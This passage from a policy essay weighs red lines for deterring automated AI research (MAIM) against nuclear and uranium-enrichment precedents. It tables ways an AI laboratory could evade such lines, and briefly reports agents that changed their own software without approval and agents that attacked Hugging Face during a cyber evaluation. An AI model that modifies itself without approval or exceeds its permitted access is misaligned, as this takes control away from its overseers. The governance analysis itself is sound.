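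Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because explosive power varies continuously. The smallest American nuclear warhead of the Cold War could explode with the force of about 10 tons of TNT. The conventional bomb the United States dropped on a tunnel complex in Afghanistan in 2017 had a force of about 11 tons. Small nuclear weapons also release radiation, but the two classes overlap in blast. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

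Schelling granted that a small nuclear weapon might do no more damage than a large conventional one, but he wrote that nuclear weapons were set apart by "a powerful tradition that they are different". Each side expected the other to treat any nuclear explosion as a new kind of war, and this expectation was as real as a physical difference. A ban on any nuclear use requires enemies only to notice whether a nuclear weapon has gone off, while a limit of "only small ones" would have required them to agree, in the middle of a war, on how small a weapon had to be and how large each explosion was.

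Limits of this kind share three features. They are qualitative, forbidding a kind of act rather than an amount of it. They are simple enough to state in a few words without exceptions. And they are visible to both sides, so each can see a violation and knows the other can see it too. Geographic limits can have the same features. In the Korean War, the Yalu River, which marks the Chinese border, was an obvious place for American bombers to stop, and no one had to negotiate over it.

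### What a crossing reveals

Schelling's theory helps with a problem that salami tactics pose for MAIM. In the earlier example, the rival took 24 steps that each did about 42 units of harm, for a total of 1,000, while sabotage would have done the state 100 units of harm. The state had reason either never to act or to attack before the rival had done anything wrong.

A conspicuous line gives the state a reason to wait and a reason to act later. Suppose that, while the rival stays behind the line, the state thinks there is a 5% chance that it means to go all the way. The expected harm is 50 units, less than the cost of sabotage, so the state waits. If the rival then crosses a line that both sides recognise, the state learns something about its intentions. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the rival means to go all the way become

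new odds = old odds × L,

where L is the chance that such a rival would cross the line, divided by the chance that a rival who meant to stop would cross it.

The old odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If hardly any rival who meant to stop would cross the line, L might be 30, and the chance that this one means to go all the way rises to about 61%. The expected harm is then about 610 units, so sabotage that ended the project for good would be well worth 100 units, even though the latest step did only 42 units of harm. This largely answers the objection that a line does not track the harm. A crossing that does little direct damage, such as a tiny nuclear explosion, can still justify a response if it reveals enough about what will follow.

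Sabotage becomes worthwhile in this example once the chance passes 10%, which requires L to be at least 19/9, or about 2.1. Many possible lines in AI research would fall short of that. In the ordinary course of business, Google passed the point where AI wrote half of its new code, and any large software company with good coding agents probably will too. A company that intends to stop is about as likely to pass that mark as one that doesn't, so L is close to 1 and a rival learns almost nothing from the crossing.

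### How states get round red lines

Schelling also described how a simple rule can fail. In *Arms and Influence* he wrote that a child must have invented salami tactics. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. "Do not go in the water" is a plainly worded qualitative rule, and both sides can see the child, but the parents failed to react when he put his feet in. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, cites North Korea's record of limited violence as a classic example of salami tactics between states, since North Korea calibrates each act to stay below the point at which South Korea and the United States would retaliate.

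The political scientist Dan Altman studied such behaviour systematically in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015). He thinks that states in a crisis often use a fait accompli: they look for a weak place in the opponent's red line, take what they can there, and leave the opponent to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. The usual view is that states win crises by convincing an opponent that they are willing to fight. Altman finds that red lines are especially vulnerable if they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

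| Weakness | What is wrong with the line | How an AI laboratory could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing conspicuous marks the place where it runs | Go from 50% automated to 52% and ask why the last 2% should matter |
| Imprecise | The two sides cannot tell exactly where it runs | Dispute what counts as "autonomous" |
| Incomplete | It leaves open another route to the same gain | Keep one person in a process that AI otherwise runs |
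| Unverifiable | The deterring state cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it | Automate internal research and release nothing |

"Arbitrary" has a narrower sense here than in most complaints about AI thresholds, close to Schelling's. A line along a river is not arbitrary in this sense, even if it is unfair, because the river sets it apart from other possible lines. Arbitrariness and imprecision are also separate weaknesses. A limit of exactly 1,000 AI researchers would be precise but arbitrary, while a ban on "dangerous self-improvement" would forbid a distinct kind of act but leave unclear exactly what counted.

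Altman collected every land grab by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Since most territory is neither, this is good evidence that states seek out such places. The list is weaker evidence of how often a line without gray areas holds, because it omits cases where states respected a border.

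Gray areas do not guarantee success either. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of Altman's later work, points to the Kargil conflict of 1999. Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, through gaps in India's defences and occupied positions without open combat. India attacked them as soon as it found them, and Pakistan lost its gains. India kept the fighting on its own side of the line, whereas in 1965 it had answered a similar incursion by sending its army across the international border. Several scholars credit the difference to the nuclear weapons that Pakistan had since tested. The Line of Control is only an old ceasefire line, but India held back from crossing it for fear of nuclear war.

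A laboratory that automates its research in small steps has an easier task than Pakistan's army did. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how expanding powers avoid major war, identifies five conditions that make gradual expansion attractive: retaliation would also hurt the defender, reversal is unlikely, faits accomplis are easy, the aggressor can calm fears about its next move, and further gains are possible. AI research seems to meet all five. An attack on a nuclear power's data centers could escalate. Sabotage cannot make researchers forget a method that works. A laboratory can hand another task to AI inside its own buildings. Its government can reassure rivals by pointing out that banks and airlines use the same coding agents, and each improved model can help to build the next. Unlike a conqueror, a laboratory that automates its own work takes nothing from anyone, which would make a violent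 response harder to justify.

### The Beijing statement

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line for self-improving AI in a statement from Beijing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a rule against AI systems improving themselves or one another without explicit human approval and assistance.

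The rule forbids a kind of act, fits in one sentence and has the support of scientists in both China and the West. Expectations about nuclear weapons grew out of a history that both superpowers knew, and this rule is the closest thing AI research has to such a shared reference point. But its wording is unsettled, since Clymer and colleagues first write that no system should be *able* to improve itself, and a page later that none should be *allowed* to. A ban on the ability would cover any model good enough to do the work, which brings back the problem that better programming models are also better researchers, while a ban on the act would permit such models and forbid only using them to improve themselves. Laboratories could accept the second version far more easily, but a rival would have more trouble checking that they complied.

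The approval condition is the easiest part to evade, since a person who signs off on every plan without reading it has given explicit approval. Requiring "assistance" is more promising because people must contribute something, but nobody has said how much. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from American and Chinese institutions, acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

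Someone may already have broken the rule against self-improvement without approval. Agents such as ELITE changed their own software, and a strict reader would count this as a violation if no person approved each change. No government seems to have reacted. David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, supports red lines only if they are enforced, because he argues that people will otherwise inevitably break them and the lines will stop mattering. He compares the current practice to an authority that responds to a falling reservoir by moving its "do not drink below this line" sign further down.

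### A successor built without people

The rule "No AI may build its successor without human involvement" resembles "no gas" only in its wording. The rule against gas banned any use of it, so a single shell was a violation. The research rule would permit any amount of automation short of all of it, so a laboratory could point to a single remaining person as a defence. The equivalent of "no gas" would be "no AI in AI research", a line that laboratories crossed years ago and that few governments would now want to restore.

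A state could make its rule more like the gas rule by listing acts that only people may perform. For instance, it could bar AI systems from starting frontier training runs. A run starts at a definite moment and its start leaves a record, and a single run started by an AI would break the rule. Large runs also use a lot of electricity, so an outsider might at least see that one had begun.

This line would be conspicuous, but a laboratory could obey it and lose almost nothing. A company intent on recursion would have a person start the run. Under the formula above, letting an AI start it would reveal a lot about a company's intentions, but dangerous companies would take care not to do so. The rule against gas had no such loophole, because an army could not get the military benefit of gas without using it. The AI rule is incomplete in Altman's sense, so it fails the first condition on Abecassis's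 checklist.

Adding more acts to the list would make evasion harder. The rule might also require people to choose the training data, design the main experiments and judge the results. But each addition would slow a laboratory that complied honestly and would need a definition. The rule would gradually become a detailed code that two rivals would have to negotiate because they could not arrive at it by guessing.

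### Round numbers

Round numbers can be focal points too. Schelling gave the example of a car salesman whose rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 invites the buyer to take off the $7.63. A limit of 1,000 or a million AI researchers could be a focal point in the same way, and one of MAIM's authors has spoken of thousands of AIs as the mark of a recursion.

But there is no standard unit for counting AI researchers, whereas a buyer and a salesman both know what a dollar is. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run between 2 million and 200 million of them, so a limit of ten million would fall within the estimate's uncertainty. A laboratory could also lower its count by merging ten agents into one that does ten times as much. If every agent counted as a researcher, limits of 1,000 or 10,000 would already have been exceeded, because Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August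 2026, though not all of them were doing research.

States have kept to numerical limits that are not conspicuous. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and both stayed within that limit for years. To do so, they needed a negotiated text, inspections and counting rules, one of which counted every heavy bomber as a single warhead, whatever its real load. Two governments could likewise agree to count 500,000 tokens as one researcher-day. But a counting rule holds because both parties have signed it, so a state could not rely on a rival to work it out independently.

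A round share of research done by AI, such as half, is the weakest candidate. Half is an obvious place to stop on any scale, and states have tried to give certain levels of uranium enrichment a similar status, but there is no agreed meaning for half of research. Clymer and colleagues count a laboratory as having automated most of its research and engineering if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

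The definition avoids having to add up tasks, but no company will run the experiment, so somebody has to estimate both losses. Suppose laying off half the staff would halve output. If AI makes the staff 12 times as productive, as some at Anthropic reported, giving it up would cut output by about 92%, and the company crossed the line long ago. If AI makes research 1.35 times as fast, as the simple calculation from Anthropic's index suggested, giving it up would cut output by about 26%, and the company is well short of the line.

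Clymer and colleagues brought 20 specialists together for two days to agree on safeguards for developers. They do not intend the definition for deterrence, and they describe the resulting thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The definition suits their purpose because a company that is unsure whether it has crossed a threshold can adopt the safeguards early.

### What could make a line conspicuous

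Of these candidates, the Beijing rule has the best chance of becoming a focal point, provided governments read it as a ban on an act and spell out what "assistance" requires. A ban on building AI successors without people is easier to state, and it may become a focal point because people keep naming it as the endpoint. But a laboratory can stop just short of it and lose almost nothing. The numerical limits could work only under a treaty.

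The governments would first have to adopt the Beijing rule themselves, in wording that means the same in English and Chinese, because an agreement among scientists does not create expectations between armies. Each government would also need to be able to detect violations and to know that the other could too. METR's stay at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a good deal from inside a laboratory, but it did not let China see for itself, and nobody has reported a comparable arrangement at a Chinese laboratory.

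Conduct matters as well as wording. Schelling thought that governments could strengthen or blur the line around nuclear weapons by how they talked and behaved, and Eisenhower's remark about bullets tended to blur it. When Google presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a reason for optimism, it similarly makes the activity look normal. If no one responded to the first clear breach of a declared rule, the rule would probably lose its force, as the parents' rule did when they ignored the child's feet.

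A line may also need an event to fix it in people's minds. Armies had seen gas kill about 90,000 people in the First World War, and the tradition around nuclear weapons began with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, recommends monitoring AI incidents partly because they can supply the evidence needed to identify, refine and enforce red lines. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the best-known incident so far, but the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so it more naturally suggests a line about hacking than one about automated research. An accident that both governments traced to AI systems improving themselves would do far more to make the Beijing rule stand out, but some of the harm the rule was meant to prevent would already have happened.

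## Uranium enrichment as a precedent for a line on a continuous scale

States have already drawn red lines on a continuous scale in uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Uranium changes no more between 19% and 20% than between 18% and 19%, but governments have treated four levels as landmarks: 3.67%, the most that a 2015 agreement let Iran produce; 20%, the international boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium; 60%, the highest level that Iran has stockpiled; and about 90%, the usual level for weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's program, so the history of these lines is the closest thing to a test of their idea.

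### How much of the work each level represents

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium with a share f of uranium-235. It turns out P kilograms of product with a share q, and T kilograms of waste, or tails, with a share t. The work is

SWU = P × v(q) + T × v(t) − F × v(f), where v(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

The function v is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either one.

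If the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails, a kilogram of uranium at 90% takes about 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 SWU. The plant could make that kilogram from 26.6 kg of uranium at 3.67%. Producing those 26.6 kg takes 4.66 SWU per kilogram, or about 124 SWU in all, which is 64% of the total. The table gives the same calculation for the other levels, along with the work left to make enough for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, counts as 25 kg of uranium-235. The last column assumes 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, the number it could use for enrichment under the 2015 agreement, each doing 0.9 SWU a year.

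| Starting material | Share of the work towards 90% already done | Work left for one bomb's worth | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0% | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 64% | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 20% | 90% | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | 130 SWU | 10 days |

These times assume that the state has enough material at the starting level and loses no time rearranging its centrifuges. The shares of the work also depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its tails. If it left 20% in the last step, 99% of the work would be done by the time the uranium reached 60%.

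Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because it is mainly the removal of uranium-238. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Leaving losses aside, those seven are still mixed with about 185 atoms of uranium-238 at 3.67% enrichment, 28 at 20%, and fewer than five at 60%. Going from 20% to 90% therefore takes relatively little work, even though the percentages are far apart, so a state that wants a long warning has to draw its line low on the scale.

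The share of AI research that AI does may behave in the opposite way, because by Amdahl's law most of the gain in speed comes from automating the last few percent of the work. But that law describes the benefit of each step, while the table above describes the effort. Nobody has a formula for how much effort separates a laboratory that has automated 90% of its research from one that has automated all of it. Two governments that accept the same uranium measurement can agree on roughly how far the owner is from a bomb, but they could accept the same automation figure and still have no idea how far the laboratory is from a recursion.

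### Israel's line of 2012

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew the best-known line on the enrichment scale at the United Nations in September 2012, on a cartoon of a bomb. *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (Netanyahu, 2012) describes three stages, in which Iran would collect enough low-enriched, then medium-enriched, then highly enriched uranium for a bomb. He said that Iran had finished the first stage and was 70% of the way there. The formula gives a similar figure, with 71% of the work done by 5% enrichment, the top of Iran's low-enriched range. Netanyahu wanted the line drawn before Iran finished the second stage.

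Netanyahu feared a finished weapon, but he drew his red line at enrichment because Israel could find and destroy the enrichment plants. Enrichment took thousands of centrifuges in large plants, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom. He called the enrichment plants "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target".

Netanyahu did not name a quantity in his speech. According to Hibbs (2013), in *Iran's Nuclear Advance*, unconfirmed reports put the line at 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, but the amount needed for a bomb might be nearer 200 kg, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. The arithmetic supports the lower figure. If the leftover uranium (the "tails") contains 0.3% uranium-235, one bomb's worth needs about 187 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at 20%, and a more wasteful process needs more. In *Cliff Notes on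 the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann attribute a range of 240 to 250 kg to the speech, which shows how quickly people can attach a number to a line drawn without one.

Iran acted as if it took the limit seriously. By May 2013 it had produced 324 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, but it had kept only 182 kg as gas and sent the other 142 kg for conversion into uranium oxide, a solid that centrifuges cannot use. Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the stock of gas had grown very slowly since the second half of 2012.

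This is good evidence that a line on a continuous scale can influence a rival, though Iran's motive is uncertain. Iran said it needed the oxide as fuel for research reactors, and at other times that it was building confidence. Some Western officials said Iran feared an attack. Hibbs thinks nobody knows, but he points out that Iran was making oxide much faster than its one suitable reactor could use it. Fear of an attack would explain that surplus, and so would a wish for a bargaining chip.

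Iran could also have reversed the conversion. In *Reconverting Iran's U3O8 to UF6*, Hibbs (2013) estimates that it could have turned about 100 kg of oxide back into gas in roughly two weeks. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, first said that Iran could turn the oxide into bomb-grade material in less than a week, and then said one to two weeks. His remarks implied that Iran had already crossed the line. Whether he was right depended partly on how much material Iran would lose in reconversion, which Davenport and her colleagues report might be as much as 60%. With that loss, the 142 kg would have yielded about 57 kg of gas and brought the stock to 239 kg, just under the supposed line. With any smaller loss, Iran would have passed it.

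This ambiguity was tolerable because the IAEA monitored the conversion plant. Iran could not easily have reversed the process there in secret, and Hibbs thinks an open attempt would have immediately caused a crisis. He expected that Iran would have used a small undeclared plant instead, which was a gap in the line.

The line was also incomplete in Altman's sense, because it limited one stock of uranium but not the centrifuges that would process it. Between February and May 2013, Iran installed 886 more of its basic centrifuges and 509 of a more advanced type that was not yet producing enriched uranium. Doubling the number of working centrifuges would halve the time needed to turn a given stock into bomb material. Hibbs concluded that Iran's steady progress was making a limited military strike less credible by the day, even though Iran had not crossed the Israeli line.

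In late 2013 the stock of gas began to rise again. Ynet reported that Iran had stopped converting the gas between 20 August and 5 November, partly for maintenance. By January 2014 Iran held 209 kg, below 240 kg but above Hibbs's lower estimate. If the lower estimate was right, Iran crossed the line and Israel did not attack. By then Iran had signed an interim agreement with six powers, and World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* reports that Iran had diluted or converted all 209 kg by July 2014.

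### Limits designed around a year of warning

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action replaced a line that Israel had drawn alone with negotiated limits. American negotiators started from breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In October 2012, *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) cited an estimate of as little as two to four months for Iran. The Obama administration wanted at least a year.

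The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of low-enriched gas at 300 kg, limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 basic centrifuges, and gave inspectors wide access. The SWU formula shows how these limits worked together. A stock of 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, which at 3.67% represents about 945 SWU of work already done. Enriching natural uranium into enough material for a bomb takes 5,360 SWU, so Iran would still have had to do about 4,415. Its permitted centrifuges could do about 4,550 a year, so breakout would have taken a little under twelve months. This rough estimate is close to the negotiators' target, though they used more detailed models.

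Limiting only one quantity would not have been enough. With the same 5,060 centrifuges and a large enough stock of uranium enriched to 60%, the breakout time would have been ten days. By the earlier margin formula, a red line's safety margin depends on how fast a rival can cover the remaining distance. Both sides could calculate that margin before they signed the deal.

The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018, and Iran later passed the agreement's limits in stages. It exceeded both the limit on its enriched uranium stock and the 3.67% enrichment cap in July 2019. It returned to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. The explosion may not have caused the move to 60%, but it gave Iran an occasion for it. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI laboratory would similarly risk prompting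 the rival to automate faster.

None of these steps brought an air strike at the time. By early 2022 Iran had about 182 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or roughly 270 kg in gas form, which exceeded any estimate of the 2012 line. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants for another three years. In the meantime, American statements became vaguer. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch", and his envoy's warning about advances that came "too close for comfort". Neither statement specified how much enriched uranium would be too much. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* had already warned that constantly shifting lines destroy the credibility of the states that draw them. Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, was still urging the United States to choose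 a line, declare it and enforce it.

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program, but estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. By the agency's yardstick, that was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

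The strikes on Iran give defenders of MAIM some encouragement, because a determined state found large, fixed industrial plants and wrecked them. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the strikes left it unclear how much danger remained. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

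Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has been unable to verify the 60% stock since the attack, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. The agency could estimate the stock to a tenth of a kilogram before the bombing, but seventeen months later no outsider could confirm where it was.

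The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June, Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that a draft memorandum would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, but the two sides soon disagreed over the Strait of Hormuz. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that talks were still stuck on 1 December. In October, US Vice President JD Vance had said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity, and Murphy notes that it was unclear what he meant.

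Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior Iranian official, has suggested enriching uranium to 90% for propulsion systems. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that this was not an official decision, and that there is no verified evidence that Iran moved towards a bomb while inspectors were shut out.

Hendrycks et al. expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Iran's record partly supports this. It accepted wide inspections in 2015 after years of threats, though sanctions and the offer to lift them probably mattered at least as much. After the strikes, however, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that requests for access might be a way of finding out how well American weapons had worked, and a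 lawmaker asked whether some inspectors were spies. Whether or not these claims are true, a government whose laboratories had just been sabotaged could easily make similar ones about visiting AI evaluators. So carrying out the threat once could deprive the attacker of the information it needs to decide whether to do so again.

### Other lines against nuclear weapons

An enrichment percentage is one of several possible red lines against nuclear weapons. In a 2017 article in *The Nonproliferation Review*, Altman and fellow political scientist Nicholas Miller applied Altman's four weaknesses of red lines to nonproliferation. They compared red lines against a nuclear test, a finished weapon, a weapons program and the plants that make bomb material.

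A test is easy to recognise, but a state can build weapons without one, as South Africa did. A ban on having weapons depends on how its terms are defined. Israel had promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador in Washington argued that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. When India set off a nuclear device in 1974, it called the explosion peaceful.

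A ban on weapons programs is also hard to define. Altman and Miller use two standard historical datasets that disagree about which states ever pursued the bomb. One classes Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having only explored it, while the other classes them as having pursued it. If historians cannot settle this decades later, two rival governments would probably disagree about whether a laboratory was "pursuing" an intelligence recursion. Limits on bomb material are more concrete, but a state that watches reactors and the plants that extract plutonium from their fuel can overlook enrichment, a separate route to that material.

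The Israeli and American positions on Iran show why it matters where the line is drawn. Hymans and Gratias contrast Obama's line against an Iranian weapon with Netanyahu's line against the capability to build one. They argue that Netanyahu's line treats enough highly enriched uranium as practically the same as a bomb. The American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, thought in 2012 that Iran would need about a year to make a bomb and another one or two to fit it to a missile. On Obama's view, most of that time still remained when Iran reached Netanyahu's line. Netanyahu did not trust intelligence agencies to find a small weapons workshop in time.

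MAIM requires the same choice, with superintelligence as the weapon and automated research as the enrichment plant. The equivalent of Obama's line would work less well here, because a state with enough enriched uranium still has to engineer a weapon separately, while a laboratory that had automated its research would already have the tool it needed to reach superintelligence.

### States that stop short of a bomb

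Many states have stayed close to the nuclear threshold for decades without provoking an attack. These states have nuclear latency, meaning they could build nuclear weapons quickly but have not done so. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists every enrichment and reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012, in about thirty countries. Its initial analysis suggests that latent states were less often the targets of military disputes. This correlation may arise partly because many of these states are rich or have powerful allies.

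States have responded to similar nuclear plants in very different ways, depending on what they believed about the owner. Japan is the usual example of a country trusted with such plants. It enriches uranium and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, that is enough for about 5,000 bombs. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium. But in the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea to give up plans for extracting plutonium, although both were its allies. Iran fell under suspicion for good reason, since Hibbs says it systematically deceived the IAEA for nearly twenty years. These differences fit Lebovic's complaint that tangible indicators distract from a rival's goals, and they mean that deterrence never depended on the level of enrichment alone.

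Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, explains in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) why states may gain from stopping partway. A state that wants concessions for not building a bomb has to show both that it could build one and that it would stop if it got what it wanted. Both are believable in a middle range, because with too little technology the threat is weak, and with too much nobody believes the promise to stop. Fuhrmann argues in *Influence without Arms* (2024) that latent states can even deter attacks without weapons, partly because an attack might push them into building some.

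An AI laboratory would find it harder to stay in such a range. Japan can keep its plutonium under inspection for years without getting any closer to a weapon, but an AI company that stood still would lose customers to its rivals. It has to keep releasing better coding models, and each one increases its ability to automate research. Its government could not easily offer to stop at the present level, and a rival government might not know what that level was. The United States and China also do not see each other as they see Japan. Each might regard its own laboratories as latent and harmless while the other saw them as a threat, as Israel saw Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

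### Where the comparison fails

Some objections to a red line on AI research apply equally to uranium enrichment. Enrichment is continuous, each step is small, and a state can stay under a limit on one quantity while increasing another. Iran could justify 20% uranium as fuel for research reactors, including four it had not built. States have also hidden enrichment plants, and Netanyahu admitted that intelligence agencies had missed one inside a mountain for more than two years. Iran still held down its stock of 20% uranium in 2013, which suggests that these features alone do not make a red line impossible.

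But an inspector can physically measure the uranium-235 in a sample, and the two sides argued much more about the purpose of Iran's enrichment than about its level. The main measures of AI research give conflicting results even at a single company. The IAEA has standard methods, trained inspectors and a legal right to check declared material, while METR's three months at Anthropic depended on the company's consent. Iran and its adversaries could also read the same inspection reports, and Netanyahu told the General Assembly that his figures came from public IAEA reports. Rival governments have no comparable reports on AI laboratories.

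Civilian demand for uranium also falls at higher enrichment levels. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, so a state with a large stock at 60% needs to explain why it has it. It could cite uses such as submarine reactors, but these apply to few countries. Automated AI research has no comparable drop in civilian demand. Better agents are more useful to banks and airlines as well as to AI laboratories, so the civilian reasons for building them get stronger as the danger grows.

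Centrifuges are dual-use because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they only enrich uranium, and inspectors can measure the product to see how far it was enriched. A data center can serve customers and run automated experiments on the same day, and neither activity leaves a material that inspectors can measure. Iran could also give up its 20% enriched uranium by diluting it, but a laboratory has no similar way to undo what its researchers have learned.

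Netanyahu's reasoning suggests that MAIM's line is in the wrong place. He drew his line at enrichment rather than the detonator because Iran could make a detonator in a small room, while Israel could see the large enrichment plants. Automated AI research is more like the detonator, because it is software running in a building that looks the same from outside whatever the software is doing. Computing power is more like the enrichment plants, as Abecassis also concluded when he proposed deterring the concentration of chips. Data centers, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider hard to hide, are probably easier to find than centrifuge plants.

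A limit on computing power would still lack one advantage of a limit on enrichment. The separative work needed for a bomb is the same every year, so the 2015 negotiators could fix a number and know what it would mean later. The computing power needed for a given level of AI falls as software improves. On Chan and colleagues' figure, software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. Suppose that a limit on chips left a rival twelve months of work away from a dangerous system. If the rival kept within the limit but improved its software at that pace for a year, the same work would then take

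12 / 2^(12/4.5) ≈ 1.9 months.

To keep the original year of warning, the two sides would have to cut the permitted computing power more than sixfold every year. Iran and the United States both had difficulty keeping to an agreement with fixed limits, and the United States left it while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied.

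## Deterring without a precise automation threshold

A threat can restrain a rival before anyone has fixed its precise limit. Iran, for example, held down its stock of 20% uranium in 2013 although Israel had never announced the exact amount that would bring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja build their main defence of MAIM on this idea. They argue that deterrence means shaping a rival's view of the risks it runs, and that a precise red line is only one way to do that. Another is strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving a limit, or the response to crossing it, vague. States could begin with an ambiguous line around dangerous AI projects and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, early and limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

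If this works, the difficulty of measuring automation matters much less. A laboratory would not need to know whether AI did 26% or 40% of its research, only that it was approaching something its rival would not tolerate.

### Vague about what?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is the American power grid. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the grid.

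It is hard to tell how much the ambiguity helped to prevent a blackout, because a state would gain little by blacking out American cities unless it was already at war. Even if the nuclear threat has prevented a blackout, it has also not stopped rivals from preparing for one. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Automating AI research is more like those preparations than like a blackout, since rivals mostly fear what comes after it.

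Both sides also know that the American threat is about an invasion of Taiwan, which, like a citywide blackout, they would recognize without a definition. Ambiguity makes a rival cautious only if the rival knows what to be cautious about, and the two sides have no such shared picture of AI research, as the mismatch between Anthropic's scale and the Chinese researchers' road map shows. If Washington warned Beijing against "dangerous automation", a Chinese official might sincerely picture something that no Chinese laboratory was doing.

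### Rules and standards

Hendrycks and Khoja also note that the law often relies on words such as "reasonable" and still constrains behaviour. They describe tax law as one of the few areas without such words, and as particularly fragile. This overstates the contrast, since American courts can disallow a tax benefit from a deal with no economic substance even if the deal meets the letter of the code. But the courts' need for that power supports their larger point that precise wording makes it easier for people to follow a rule's words while defeating its purpose. A laboratory would be doing this if it met a limit on automated research by having a person approve each plan in ten minutes.

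The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave this choice its standard analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what the law forbids before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every driver and judge has to work it out again. If writing a rule costs F more than writing a standard, and each use of the standard costs c more than a use of the rule, a rule is worth writing when it will govern enough cases, n, that

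F < n × c.

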